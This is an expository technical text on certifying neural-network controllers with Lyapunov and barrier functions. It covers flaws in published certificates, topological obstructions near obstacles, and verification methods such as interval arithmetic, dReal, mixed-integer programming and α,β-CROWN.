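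Their proof establishes arrival without solving the equation. On the band 1 ≤ s ≤ 2, s grows at a rate of at least 1.5, so a trajectory can stay in the band for at most 2/3 of a time unit. The solution doesn't exist for that long, but it must leave the band before it ends because the band is compact. Since s is increasing, it leaves through s = 2.

The errors in the last column of the table concern edges. Prajna and Rantzer's 2007 theorem uses a function B that is at most zero at the starting states, decreases outside the target, and is positive on the edge of the allowed region except where that edge is also the edge of the target. In the counterexample, the state moves straight up (u' = 0, v' = 1), the allowed region is the closed unit disc, and the target is its interior. The region and the target have the same edge, so B need not be positive anywhere. With B = −v and the single starting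 state (0, 1), every condition holds, but the state leaves the disc immediately and never enters the interior.

The reach-while-avoid certificate of Edwards and colleagues doesn't have these defects. It requires the safe set to be compact and V to be positive on the set's entire boundary.

One of the corrected rules is Platzer's own. With its 2010 version, one could falsely prove that a system with u' = 1 reaches u > 1 without ever leaving u ≤ 1. Tan and Platzer stress that such errors don't diminish the surveyed work. To help others avoid them, they implemented the corrected rules in KeYmaera X. Most of the implementation is about 1,500 lines of code that the user doesn't have to trust, because the prover's small core checks each step. The logic as they present it handles polynomials, so a tanh controller would require an extension.

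### What the training loss rewards

A correct theorem is useful only if the trained functions satisfy its conditions. Training makes this more likely by minimising a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the functions violate the conditions at sampled states.

Jin and colleagues average each condition over the samples and then replace a negative average by zero, so states where the condition is easily satisfied can cancel out violations elsewhere. In the table of V̇ for the one-neuron system, the six values average −0.41, so a loss of this kind would be zero even though V̇ is +0.288 at x = 2. Replacing negative values by zero before averaging gives a loss of 0.048, which reveals the violation. Dawson and colleagues use this order and add a margin, typically 0.01.

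The loss for the Lyapunov-like function has a worse problem. It is zero for V = 0, the function that is zero everywhere, whatever the controller does. This V satisfies V̇ ≤ −V but doesn't distinguish the goal from any other state. Even the idealised loss, which takes the worst case over all states instead of an average, is zero for it. So the claim that zero loss indicates a valid function is false. A margin that forces V to be positive outside the goal would fix this, and the authors do include such a margin in the idealised loss for B. (The formula for the sampled barrier loss also lacks a minus sign on the unsafe term, presumably a misprint.)

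### A grid of 500 points

Jin and colleagues recognise that a small loss is not a proof, so they add a verification step. To show that a function h is negative on a region, they propose checking that h < −Lτ at every point of a grid, where L is a Lipschitz constant of h and every state in the region is within distance τ of some grid point. The value of h at any state is at most Lτ above its value at the nearest grid point, so h is negative throughout the region. The principle is sound, and software for larger networks uses refinements of it.

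The experiments use 500 points for each set and a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ in place of Lτ, but the paper does not report L. The pendulum's domain is a 2π by 10 box. A square grid of 500 points there has a spacing of about 0.35, so some states are 0.25 away from the nearest point. The tolerance is then large enough only if L is below 0.0004, which would mean that h varies by less than 0.005 between opposite corners of the box. The planar drone has six state variables, so 500 points amount to fewer than three per axis.

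No tolerance would have been enough to prove the Lyapunov-like condition, for which h = V̇ + V. At the origin the pendulum is at rest, so V̇ = 0 and h = V ≥ 0. A grid point within τ of the origin therefore has h ≥ −Lτ and can't pass the test h < −Lτ. If every point passed with the tolerance 10⁻⁴, then 10⁻⁴ was smaller than Lτ. Leaving a neighbourhood of the goal out of the check avoids this problem, and the entry theorem permits it.

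The test for V's sign is also incomplete, because it only checks whether V is at most 10⁻⁴ at some grid point in the goal. It doesn't check whether V is positive outside the goal.

### The printed controllers

Because the paper gives its controllers in full, anyone can look for states that rule out a certificate. The easiest such state to find is an equilibrium away from the goal.

The pendulum controller trained with both certificates is u = 2.0120α − 2.1343α', where α is the angle from the hanging position. Substituting it into the pendulum equation gives

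α'' = −10 sin α + 2.012α − 2.2343α'.

This system has an equilibrium at α = 0 and another at α ≈ 2.593, where 10 sin α = 2.012α. The unsafe set contains the states whose norm is between 2.5 and 3, so the second equilibrium is unsafe. The derivative of any function along trajectories is zero at an equilibrium, so the condition Ḃ ≤ −β(B) becomes β(B) ≤ 0, which means B ≤ 0. But B has to be positive at an unsafe state, so no barrier function of the required kind exists for this controller. No Lyapunov-like function exists either, because V would have to be at most zero at this equilibrium, which is outside the goal.

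The system is also unsafe, which the missing certificate alone does not prove. When integrated numerically from α = 2 at rest, a permitted start, the state enters the unsafe ring after about 0.64 time units and reaches a norm of about 2.55. If the sign of the first gain is a misprint, correcting it removes the second equilibrium, but the same start then leads into the ring even sooner. The trajectories in the published plots avoid the ring, perhaps because they started elsewhere or because the plotted controller had different gains.

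Two other controllers fail to match their stated goals. The drone's command is a linear function of the state with no constant term, so at the origin, which is the goal, the thrust is zero and the drone accelerates downward at 0.1. The origin is therefore not an equilibrium, and trajectories can't converge to it. The closed loop has an equilibrium about 0.006 away, so the error may be unimportant in practice, but the theorem is about the origin itself.

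The vehicle controller, which should follow a circular path of radius 1, is further from meeting the conditions of its proof. With the speed, path and gains printed in the paper, the heading error has a negative derivative at every state in the domain where it is zero. A vehicle that starts exactly on the path therefore turns to one side and keeps drifting that way until it enters the unsafe set. The experiment presumably used a gentler curve or a constant steering offset that the paper doesn't mention.

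So the word "provably" in the paper's claims applies to the theorems, once they are repaired, but not to these controllers. This doesn't refute the idea of training a controller and its certificates together, which later work adopted.

### Small violations

Dawson and colleagues are more careful in their claims. They write that they "do not claim to have exhaustively verified" their certificates, and that good performance in simulation does not replace rigorous verification. They also publish plots of where the decrease condition fails.

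Each plot varies two state variables, with all the others set to zero, and shows the positive part of V̇. The plots therefore test V̇ ≤ 0, a weaker condition than V̇ ≤ −λV. The table compares the largest violation in three of the plots with the rate the theorem requires at V = c.

| Task | State variables | Largest positive V̇ found | Required V̇ where V = c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a path | 5 | 0.0225 | −1 or less |
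| Drone in three dimensions | 9 | 0.00019 | −10 or less |
| Drone among obstacles, in a vertical plane | 6 | just under 0.073 | −6 or less |

A state with V = 1 and V̇ = −0.001 would violate the car's condition by 0.999, but the plot would show no violation there.

In several tasks, including the car and the drone among obstacles, the optimisation problem also allows the controller to violate the condition at a penalty, so that the problem always has a solution. Whenever the controller does so, its command is outside the set that the theorem covers. In simulation, the method kept the system safe in every trial of the three-dimensional drone, the Segway and the satellite. The drone among obstacles reached its goal without a collision in 83% of trials, against 53% for the best version of the standard method used for comparison.

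In the main text, Dawson and colleagues argue that the remaining violations are tolerable by citing the theory of *almost Lyapunov functions*, which satisfy the decrease condition everywhere except in small regions. They say the theory applies because the violations are sparse. On their account, V may overshoot temporarily, which shrinks the certified invariant set, but the guarantees still hold. In the supplement, they suggest only that the theory may extend to certificates of their kind.

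If the violations are small, V can rise only slowly. Suppose V̇ ≤ 0.0225 held at every violating state of the car's domain. A trajectory would then have to spend at least 4.4 time units in violating states for V to rise from 0.9 to the critical level 1. If no trajectory could spend that long there, every trajectory starting with V ≤ 0.9 would be safe. Proving this requires knowing how large the violating regions are in all five dimensions and how quickly trajectories cross them. A plot of a two-dimensional slice shows neither, and regions that look isolated in the slice may be connected outside it.

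Even a tiny violation can keep a trajectory from reaching the goal. For example, under the one-neuron controller with the small training error, trajectories from the right stop just short of the goal. With V = x², the only violating states between the goal and x = 1.5 lie in an interval less than 0.001 wide. V̇ is at most 0.00014 there, less than the smallest violation in the table. Trajectories from the left enter the goal but then leave it.

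## When can no such certificate exist?

Sometimes no smooth function satisfies the conditions, so training can't remove every violation. An obstacle in the middle of the domain is enough to cause this.

A robot moves in the plane with velocity equal to its command, x' = u. The goal is the disc of radius 0.1 around the origin. The robot must avoid a round obstacle of radius 1 centred at p = (3, 0), and a wall confines it to |x| < 6. It can move in any direction at any speed, so a safe route to the goal exists from every free position. But no Lipschitz controller u = π(x) can bring the robot safely to the goal from all of these positions and keep it there.

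### A maximum inside the obstacle

Suppose V̇ ≤ −λV at every state except the goal, and V is higher on the obstacle than on a ring around it. Then the maximum of V over the region enclosed by the ring lies strictly inside the ring. At that state ∇V = 0, so V̇ = ∇V · F = 0 for any controller and dynamics, but the condition requires V̇ ≤ −λV < 0. The conditions that Dawson and colleagues used in 2021 also apply at unsafe states, so no certificate can satisfy them when there is an obstacle of this kind.

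This problem is easy to avoid. A safe trajectory never enters the obstacle, so V doesn't have to decrease there. The invariance and entry theorems require V to decrease only in Ω_c.

### A loop around the obstacle

Restricting the condition to Ω_c still leaves a problem if Ω_c surrounds the obstacle. In that case, Ω_c contains a closed curve that goes once around the obstacle. As each point on the curve moves with the closed-loop system, the points continue to form a closed curve because trajectories depend continuously on their starting states. The curve stays in Ω_c and never touches the obstacle. The number of times it winds around the obstacle is a whole number, which can't jump while the curve moves continuously, so it remains one.

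But the entry theorem implies that the whole loop is inside Ω_a after time T, and Ω_a lies in the small disc around the origin. No loop in that disc winds around an obstacle outside it. This is a contradiction, so Ω_c can't surround the obstacle.

The argument uses only the behaviour that the certificate implies, so it rules out any controller with that behaviour as well as the certificate. It also covers a robot whose state includes velocities, because we can follow the positions along the loop. *Stability and stabilization* gives a more general reason, John Milnor's theorem that the set of states a smooth system attracts to a stable equilibrium must be a smoothly deformed copy of Euclidean space. A plane with a hole in it is not such a copy.

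This impossibility depends on requiring the robot to stay at the goal. Let r be the distance from the centre of an obstacle of radius 1, and let θ be the angle around it. Under r' = −(r − 2), θ' = 1, every trajectory approaches the circle r = 2 while going around the obstacle. If the goal is a disc of radius 0.5 centred at a point on that circle, every trajectory eventually enters it without a collision. A large multiple of (r − 2)² plus a suitable function of θ is a valid reach-while-avoid certificate, even though the robot then leaves the goal and keeps circling.

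For the original task, we can see where a candidate certificate fails. Let

V(x) = |x|² / (|x|² + β(x)), with β(x) = (36 − |x|²)(|x − p|² − 1).

β is positive at free positions and zero at the wall and the obstacle's edge, so V rises from 0 at the origin to 1 at both edges. The controller u = −∇V, called steepest descent, gives V̇ = −|∇V|². Besides the origin, V has exactly one *critical point* (a state where ∇V = 0), at about (5.01, 0), directly behind the obstacle. It's a saddle. V rises toward the obstacle and toward the wall but falls to either side. A robot that starts on the axis behind the obstacle drives to the saddle and stops, while its neighbours pass the obstacle on one side or the other.

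V is about 0.43 at the saddle. The entry theorem applies for c = 0.42, where Ω_c wraps most of the way around the obstacle and leaves a gap about 1 unit wide behind it. When c is above about 0.43, the gap closes and Ω_c contains the saddle.

Every smooth V has this defect if one of its sublevel sets surrounds the obstacle. That set must contain a second critical point, because otherwise steepest descent on V would be one of the controllers that the loop argument excludes. At the second critical point ∇V = 0, so V̇ = 0 whatever the dynamics.

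### The dispute over a 2016 method

In 2016, Romdlony and Jayawardhana proposed *control Lyapunov-barrier functions* for this kind of task. Such a function W is positive on the unsafe set and at most zero somewhere, and at every safe state except the goal some command makes Ẇ negative. A formula due to Eduardo Sontag then converts W into a controller. Romdlony (2018), in *Stabilization with Guaranteed Safety of Nonlinear Systems*, reprints the method, which builds W as

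W = V + λB + κ.

The function W combines V, B and two constants, λ and κ. V is a Lyapunov function for the task without the obstacle, and B is a smooth bump that is positive on the obstacle and equal to a negative constant outside a box around it. The main theorem is that the controller brings the system to the goal from every safe start. The theorem doesn't require W to decrease inside the obstacle, so a maximum there is harmless. But the loop argument applies when the obstacle is bounded.

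In *Comment on “Stabilization with guaranteed safety using Control Lyapunov–Barrier Function”*, Braun and Kellett (2020) showed that the functions used in two of the 2016 paper's propositions can't exist, so that paper's examples don't satisfy its own assumptions. Their longer preprint, *On (the existence of) Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, states that a smooth function of this kind requires an unbounded unsafe set. The preprint's proof is informal, but the loop argument gives the same result in the plane.

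One example in the thesis is a mobile robot with x' = u and two round obstacles, the larger with radius 2 and centre (3, 0). Sontag's formula reduces to steepest descent on W here, so the robot stops at any critical point of W. If the bump extends 0.3 beyond the disc, as the text specifies, one critical point lies near (4.9, 1.3), behind the larger obstacle. The simulations did not show the robot stopping there because all six plotted trajectories miss that point.

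Braun and Kellett's examples use x' = −x + u and an obstacle shaped like a rounded square. With the square centred at (2, 2), a corner faces away from the goal, and W has a saddle behind that corner. With the square centred at (2, 0), a flat side faces away, and W has a local minimum behind it. The minimum is worse than the saddle because it traps a whole region of starting points rather than just a line. Braun and Kellett chose λ = 86,000, far above the roughly 470 that the recipe needs, but this choice doesn't cause the minimum. Reducing λ to 500 only moves it from about (2.97, 0) to (2.94, 0).

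Using separate functions for safety and progress doesn't remove the obstruction. Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025), in *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability*, call a Lyapunov function V and a barrier function *strictly compatible* if two conditions hold. Each state except the goal has a command that lowers V, and each state on the edge of the safe set has a single command that both lowers V and moves the system strictly inward. For a compact safe set, and under mild assumptions about control near the goal, they prove that such a pair exists exactly when one continuously differentiable function can certify both safety and progress.

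In the disc example with V = |x|², the conflict occurs at (4, 0), on the far edge of the obstacle, where lowering V requires moving left into the obstacle, which would violate the barrier condition. Many controllers resolve such conflicts by relaxing the Lyapunov condition and keeping the barrier condition. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada show that controllers combining the two functions can create new equilibria on the edge of the safe set. Some of these attract nearby trajectories, and they can appear even in a linear system with one convex unsafe set.

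### Reaching the goal from almost every start

Robotics researchers had accepted a weaker guarantee decades earlier. Koditschek and Rimon (1990), in *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, constructed *navigation functions* for regions with round obstacles and for any region that can be smoothly deformed into one. *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek* lists four defining conditions:

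- the function is at least twice continuously differentiable;
- its only local minimum is at the goal;
- it has the same, maximal value on every edge of the free space;
- its matrix of second derivatives is invertible at every critical point.

The V with the saddle at (5.01, 0) is a navigation function, the k = 1 case of the standard formula |x|²/(|x|^(2k) + β)^(1/k) for a goal at the origin.

Steepest descent on a navigation function is safe from every free start, because V never increases and is highest at the edges. The robot also reaches the goal unless its start leads to another critical point. Such starts form a set of *measure zero*, meaning zero area in the plane or zero volume in space. In the example, they are the points of the axis between the obstacle and the wall. In a plane region with M obstacles, the number of minima minus the number of saddles plus the number of maxima of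 such a function equals 1 − M, so a function with one minimum has at least M saddles.

The shape of an obstacle determines whether the critical point behind it is a saddle or a local minimum. For a related controller, *A Smooth Penalty-Based Feedback Law for Reactive Obstacle Avoidance with Convergence Guarantees* (2025) proves that an unwanted equilibrium is unstable if, in at least one direction along the obstacle's edge, the edge curves more sharply there than the contour of the goal function. This agrees with Braun and Kellett's two squares, one with a corner at the back and the other with a flat side. For round obstacles and squared distance to the goal, *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles* (2016) shows that the standard formula always works once k is large enough. The formula may fail with ellipsoidal obstacles, and *Navigation of a Quadratic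 Potential with Ellipsoidal Obstacles* (2019) describes the local minimum that can then appear on the side opposite the goal.

A randomly chosen start has probability zero of being an exception, but starts near an exception take a long time to reach the goal. Near the saddle in the example, the distance from the axis grows roughly like e^(0.096t), so each tenfold reduction in the initial distance adds about 24 time units to the journey. No single deadline therefore covers all the successful starts. A set of starts can share a deadline only if it leaves out a strip around the exceptions, as Ω_0.42 does.

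### When a certificate must exist

Converse Lyapunov theorems start from a system's behaviour and prove that a certificate exists. In 1949, José Luis Massera proved that if an equilibrium of a continuously differentiable system is *asymptotically stable* (nearby trajectories stay near it and converge to it), then a continuously differentiable Lyapunov function exists around it. In 1996, Lin, Sontag and Wang extended this to goal sets and to systems with bounded disturbances, and obtained infinitely differentiable Lyapunov functions.

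The basic construction adds up a cost along each trajectory. Choose a function ω that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and let

V(x) = ∫ ω(x(t)) dt, from t = 0 to infinity, along the trajectory that starts at x.

If the integral converges and is smooth enough, V̇ = −ω, because moving along the trajectory uses up the cost at rate ω. For the one-neuron system with ω = x², changing the variable from time to position gives

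V(x) = ∫ s²/(2 tanh(s) − s) ds, from 0 to x.

This V grows without limit as |x| approaches 1.915, the edge of the set of starts that return to zero.

Similar theorems cover safety. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (2020) treats stability under safety constraints and tasks that require the system to reach a goal and stay there. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (Mestres and Cortés, 2024) gives conditions under which a single function or a compatible pair must exist. Quartz and colleagues also construct a function that has the safe set as an exact sublevel set. They prove this by dividing V(x) by the value of V where the trajectory through x crosses the edge of the safe set, so the new function equals 1 everywhere on the edge.

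This is consistent with the loop argument, because the theorems assume that the controller already works on the region, and no smooth controller works on a region that surrounds an obstacle.

The converse theorems also don't provide a practical way to find V. With more than one state variable, evaluating the integral usually means solving the differential equation from every starting state. On a compact region, a large enough tanh network can approximate a smooth V and its gradient closely enough to keep V̇ negative outside a neighbourhood of the goal. But the theorems don't specify the network size needed, and training may produce weights that violate the condition even when other weights would satisfy it. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the controller is bad. To rule out a certificate on a region, it is enough to find an equilibrium or a closed orbit in that region outside the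 goal.

### Ways around the obstruction

To serve every start and remain at the goal, the controller has to change. One option is to let the command jump. For an obstacle of radius 0.5 around (0, 2), Braun and Kellett use the function

V(x) = max{x₁² + x₂², 40 − 25(|x₁| + |x₂ − 2|)}.

The second part of V is a pyramid over the obstacle. Behind the obstacle, the two parts meet on the axis at about (0, 3.19). From there V falls in the directions (1, −½) and (−1, −½), but it rises along their average, (0, −½). The controller must therefore steer to one side, and its command jumps at the axis. Because of this jump, the standard theory of differential equations no longer applies, and measurement noise near the axis can make the controller switch sides repeatedly. A tanh or ReLU network can't reproduce the jump exactly, because its output is continuous however steeply it changes, so the loop argument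 still applies to it.

A controller with memory can use several certificates in sequence. In the disc example, let w = (4.9, 0.8). The disc of radius 1 around w contains the saddle but no part of the obstacle or the wall. The first stage uses u = w − x, with |x − w|² as the certificate, and brings every state in that disc to within 0.1 of w in at most ln(10) ≈ 2.3 time units. All those end states are in Ω_0.42, so the second stage can use steepest descent on the navigation function. The total deadline is the sum of the deadlines for the two stages. The same idea can certify a spacecraft controller that acts in discrete steps. But the command now depends on the stage as well as the position, and someone has to design the stages and prove that each one ends where the next can begin. Romdlony's thesis uses such switching in a later chapter to escape unwanted equilibria, assuming a suitable second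 controller is available.

Random motion can also push the robot off a saddle. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) shows that smooth feedback with added noise can stabilise a target in any connected open region with a smooth boundary. The robot then converges to the target with probability one, but its arrival time is random.

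## How are the conditions checked for a neural network?

The invariance and entry theorems require inequalities that hold at every state in a region, but a computer can evaluate V̇ at only finitely many states. To cover the remaining states, a verification program has to bound how much V̇ can vary near the evaluated states, or bound V̇ over whole boxes of states.

For the one-neuron system, the inequality to prove is

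V̇ = 2x(x − 2 tanh x) < 0 for 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.5.

We proved the condition earlier from the shape of the ratio tanh(x)/x. Now we prove it again, using only steps that a program could also apply to a network with thousands of neurons. V̇ has the same value at x and −x, so we only need to check positive x.

### Checking a grid of points

The grid test that Jin and colleagues tried with 500 points requires V̇ < −Lτ at every grid point, where L is a Lipschitz constant of V̇ and every state is within τ of a grid point. In the example, L can be 1.5. V̇ is closest to zero at x = 0.1, where it equals −0.0199, so Lτ must be smaller than 0.0199. A grid of 54 evenly spaced points is fine enough.

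With n state variables, the centre of a grid cell is √n times as far from the nearest grid point as with one variable, so each axis needs about 54√n points and the whole grid about (54√n)ⁿ. The table assumes the same L, margin and side length throughout.

| State variables | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54 |
| 2 | 5,800 |
| 4 | 140 million |
| 6 | 5 × 10¹² |
| 12 | 2 × 10²⁷ |

At a billion points per second, six variables take about an hour and a half, and twelve take about 58 billion years.

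The constant L must also be a proven bound. Multiplying the norms of a network's weight matrices gives one, but it is usually much larger than necessary, and doubling L multiplies the number of grid points by 2ⁿ. A uniform grid also uses more points than necessary, because the smallest margin in the region determines the spacing throughout. For example, V̇ is below −0.9 between x = 0.9 and x = 1.5, and a single grid point would be enough for that interval.

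### Bounding V̇ over a whole interval

*Interval arithmetic* computes with ranges instead of numbers. For x between 1.15 and 1.5, it goes as follows:

- tanh x is between 0.817 and 0.906, because tanh is increasing;
- x − 2 tanh x is between 1.15 − 1.812 = −0.662 and 1.5 − 1.634 = −0.134;
- 2x is between 2.3 and 3, so V̇ is between −1.99 and −0.30.

This proves that V̇ is negative at every state in the interval. The bounds are loose, since the true range is −1.12 to −0.93, but the condition depends only on the sign of V̇.

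On the full interval from 0.1 to 1.5, the same steps put x − 2 tanh x between −1.72 and 1.31, which leaves the sign open. We therefore cut the interval in half, try each half, and halve again wherever the test fails. After five cuts, six pieces cover the interval and all of them pass:

[0.1, 0.1875], [0.1875, 0.275], [0.275, 0.45], [0.45, 0.8], [0.8, 1.15], [1.15, 1.5].

This procedure, called *branch and bound*, makes the pieces small only where the margin is small, and it needs no Lipschitz constant. With more state variables, the pieces are boxes, and in the worst case their number still grows exponentially with the dimension.

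### What the answer of a satisfiability solver means

A satisfiability solver searches for a counterexample. To prove the decrease condition, we use it to search for a state with 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 1.5 and V̇ ≥ 0. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such state exists and the condition holds.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, describe how the solver dReal checks the conditions for networks of tanh neurons. It uses interval arithmetic to bound the functions over a box, discards the box if these bounds prove the condition there, and otherwise splits the box in two. They point out that no algorithm can decide such questions exactly over an unbounded state space when the questions involve functions like sine. dReal therefore works on a bounded domain with a tolerance δ > 0.

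Because of the tolerance δ, dReal may report a violation that doesn't exist, but it won't miss a real one. "Unsatisfiable" means that no counterexample exists, while "δ-satisfiable" means only that some state would count as a counterexample if every inequality were loosened by δ. In the one-neuron system, V̇ is about −2x² near zero, so with δ = 10⁻⁴ the solver may report a violation anywhere in |x| < 0.007, although V̇ is negative there except at x = 0. Hu and colleagues handle this by sampling states around the box that dReal returns and keeping only those that violate the original condition.

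Loosening the inequality by a small tolerance weakens the conclusion. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues includes a small program that accepts a certificate for a controller that acts in steps if V(next) ≤ 0.9V + 10⁻⁶. This lets V rise slightly when it is very small. Applying the inequality repeatedly shows that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵ or less, but not that it tends to zero.

### Mixed-integer programming for ReLU networks

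A *mixed-integer linear program* maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, where some of the variables must be 0 or 1. It can describe a ReLU neuron exactly. Let s be the neuron's input, with ℓ ≤ s ≤ u and ℓ < 0 < u. Then y = max(0, s) holds exactly when some a in {0, 1} satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ ua, y ≤ s − ℓ(1 − a).

These inequalities force y = s when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The solver maximises the violation of the decrease condition over all states and all values of the a's. If the maximum is negative, the condition holds everywhere.

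These methods give an exact answer, but N neurons of uncertain sign allow up to 2^N sign combinations. A good solver skips most of them, but sometimes too many remain to check. The dynamics must also be piecewise linear or be given piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. According to the tutorial, these methods suit relatively shallow networks. They don't apply directly to the one-neuron example, because tanh isn't piecewise linear.

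### Linear bounds

Interval arithmetic failed on the full interval because it treated x and tanh x as if they varied independently. The upper bound of 1.31 combines x = 1.5 with the value of tanh at 0.1. Bounds that are linear in x keep the connection. For positive x the graph of tanh bends downward, so it lies above the chord between its endpoints:

tanh x ≥ 0.0421 + 0.5753x for 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 1.5.

(Both coefficients are rounded down, which keeps the line below the graph.) Therefore

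x − 2 tanh x ≤ −0.0842 − 0.1506x ≤ −0.099.

Since 2x is at least 0.2, V̇ is at most −0.0198. A single linear bound therefore proves that V̇ is negative on the whole interval. With interval arithmetic, this required splitting the interval into six pieces.

The program α,β-CROWN automates this for large networks. It represents V̇ as a graph of elementary operations and bounds each operation above and below by linear functions. For a ReLU neuron whose input s lies between ℓ and u, with ℓ < 0 < u, the upper line joins (ℓ, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line is αs, with a tunable slope α between 0 and 1. The program works backward from the output, replacing each quantity with a linear bound in the quantities that feed into it, until only the state variables remain. The sign of each quantity's coefficient determines whether the program uses the upper or the lower bound.

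A linear function takes its largest value over a box at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients determine which corner. If the bound doesn't determine the sign of V̇, the program splits the box. One rule is to split the side i with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − ℓᵢ), where aᵢ is the coefficient of xᵢ, since that variable changes the bound most. The program is fast mainly because a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

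V̇ also contains the gradient of V. The program adds the steps of the chain rule to the computation graph and bounds them like any other operation. For tanh neurons, the gradient involves the bell-shaped function 1 − tanh²(s). In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) derived lines that bound this function directly, because combining separate bounds for tanh and for squaring gave a result that was too loose.

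The products are the harder part. V̇ is a sum of terms ∂V/∂xᵢ · Fᵢ, one for each state variable. If p ≥ ℓ_p and q ≥ ℓ_q, then (p − ℓ_p)(q − ℓ_q) ≥ 0, which rearranges to the linear bound

pq ≥ ℓ_q p + ℓ_p q − ℓ_p ℓ_q.

The error of this bound is (p − ℓ_p)(q − ℓ_q), so halving both ranges cuts the largest possible error to a quarter. But more state variables mean more products to bound and more directions in which to split the boxes.

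α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes, while the theorems concern sublevel sets, whose shape depends on the network. The tutorial therefore uses the program to prove that every state in a surrounding box satisfies at least one of V̇ ≤ −κV, V > c₂ or V < c₁. A small box passes once the bounds show that one of the three alternatives holds throughout it.

### Why the check fails near the equilibrium

Near an equilibrium, the inequality V̇ < 0 has almost no margin. In the one-neuron system, V̇ is the product of 2x and x − 2 tanh x. On the interval [0, u], interval arithmetic gives upper bounds of 2u and u for these factors, so the upper bound on V̇ is 2u², which is positive for every u > 0. Bisection therefore never finishes, because the check always fails on the piece next to zero.

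For a trained network, violations of the decrease condition near the goal can be real. If the lowest point of V is slightly off the equilibrium, V has to rise along some trajectories from that point toward the equilibrium.

The simplest remedy, which the entry theorem allows, is to leave out a small sublevel set and claim only that trajectories enter it. The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues states this as a theorem with two levels, 0 < c₁ < c₂. It assumes that

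- V̇ < 0 at every state of the domain with c₁ < V ≤ c₂;
- at every state on the edge of the domain with V ≤ c₂, the velocity points inward.

Under these assumptions, the sets V ≤ c₁ and V ≤ c₂ are both forward-invariant, and every trajectory that starts in the larger set enters the smaller one in finite time. The second assumption replaces the requirement that V exceed c₂ on the whole edge, so the larger set may touch the edge.

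The claim about finite time does not follow from these assumptions, because they leave out the states where V = c₁. If one of those states is an equilibrium, a trajectory may never reach the goal, as in the earlier example of x' = −x with the goal [−1, 0]. The tutorial restates the theorem with V̇ ≤ −κV in place of V̇ < 0, which guarantees arrival within time ln(c₂/c₁)/κ.

The gap doesn't affect a certificate that a verifier has confirmed by branch and bound. Such a run ends with finitely many boxes, and the verifier's upper bound on V̇ is negative for every box that contains a state with c₁ < V ≤ c₂. The largest of these bounds is some −ε < 0, so the entry theorem applies with that constant rate.

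The inner set left out is usually a small part of the certified region. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables, the paper reports c₁ = 0.0106 and c₂ = 0.99. The set V ≤ c₁ covers 0.025% of the certified area.

### Proving convergence to the equilibrium itself

To prove convergence all the way, we can divide by the quantity that vanishes. In the one-neuron system,

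V̇/V = 2 − 4 tanh(x)/x,

which tends to −2 at the equilibrium instead of 0. For positive x, tanh x ≥ x − x³/3, so V̇/V ≤ −2 + (4/3)x². The right side is negative for |x| ≤ 1.2. This one line of algebra covers the neighbourhood where the solver would fail, and only the states from 1.2 to 1.5 are left to check by computer.

The form V_p(x)e^(G(x)) that Liu uses to keep sublevel sets compact also helps here. V_p is already proved to decrease near the equilibrium, and the network G is shifted so that G(0) = 0. Then

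V̇/V = V̇_p/V_p + ∇G · F.

If the linear part of the system is stable, the first term stays below a fixed negative number near the equilibrium. The second term tends to zero because F does, whatever weights training produces. To turn this into an explicit test, Liu takes a ball of radius ρ around the equilibrium and adds a bound on ∇G · F to a bound on the error from replacing F by its leading terms. If the sum is smaller than the margin of the first term, V decreases everywhere in the ball except at its centre. A solver then checks the states outside the ball and the edge of the domain. When the leading terms of F have a degree d above 1, Liu also divides by the distance to the equilibrium raised to the power d − 1, so that the margin still does not vanish.

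Hu and colleagues also exclude a ball, of radius σ, and use a different certificate inside it. They compute a quadratic function from the linearised closed loop and use a bound on the second derivatives of F to find a radius up to which the function decreases. A trajectory that enters the excluded ball converges if σ is below a certain threshold. For a controlled version of the Lorenz system, which is chaotic without control, σ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.83. For a magnetically levitated ball, σ is 0.04 and the threshold is 0.062.

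This inner step isn't a proof as carried out, because Hu and colleagues take the largest second derivative at densely sampled states as the bound, and the true maximum may be larger. They also sample only within radius σ but use the result at larger distances. Interval bounds on the second derivatives over the larger ball would fix both problems. So far, dReal has verified the decrease condition for these two systems only outside the excluded ball.

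### Certificates with corners

For a ReLU certificate, as explained earlier, it is enough to check the decrease condition on every linear piece, including its edges. If F is continuous, a bound V̇ ≤ −ε inside each piece also holds on its edges, because ∇V is constant on the piece. The edges therefore add no new mathematical condition, but they cause two problems for software.

Automatic differentiation returns a single slope at a corner. For max(0, s) at s = 0 that slope is usually 0, so a program that evaluates V̇ at that state tests only one side of the corner.

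Second, smaller boxes don't help. The gradient of a tanh network hardly varies over a tiny box, but a box that straddles a corner contains both slopes, however small it is. Take

V(y) = max(0, y) − max(0, −y),

which is just y written with two ReLU neurons, and the system y' = −1. V̇ is −1 everywhere. A program that bounds each neuron's slope separately finds a value between 0 and 1 for both neurons, so it places V̇ between −2 and 0 on every interval around y = 0. It can never prove that V̇ is negative there.

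Splitting on the sign of a neuron's input instead of on the state solves this problem. For y ≥ 0, the first neuron has slope 1 and the second has slope 0, so V̇ = −1, and the case y ≤ 0 is similar. The 0-or-1 variables in mixed-integer programming make the same split, and α,β-CROWN can also branch on neurons. Liu and Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by using tanh neurons. With a controller that acts in discrete steps, the condition compares two values of V and needs no gradient.

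### Rounding errors

The bounds hold for exact real arithmetic, but computers round. In single precision, which is common on graphics processors, neighbouring numbers just above 1 differ by about 10⁻⁷. Hu and colleagues define V as N(x) − N(0), where N is the network's raw output. If N is near 1 and V is close to x², then for |x| below about 0.0003 the true value of V is smaller than that spacing, and the computed sign of V or V̇ is unreliable.

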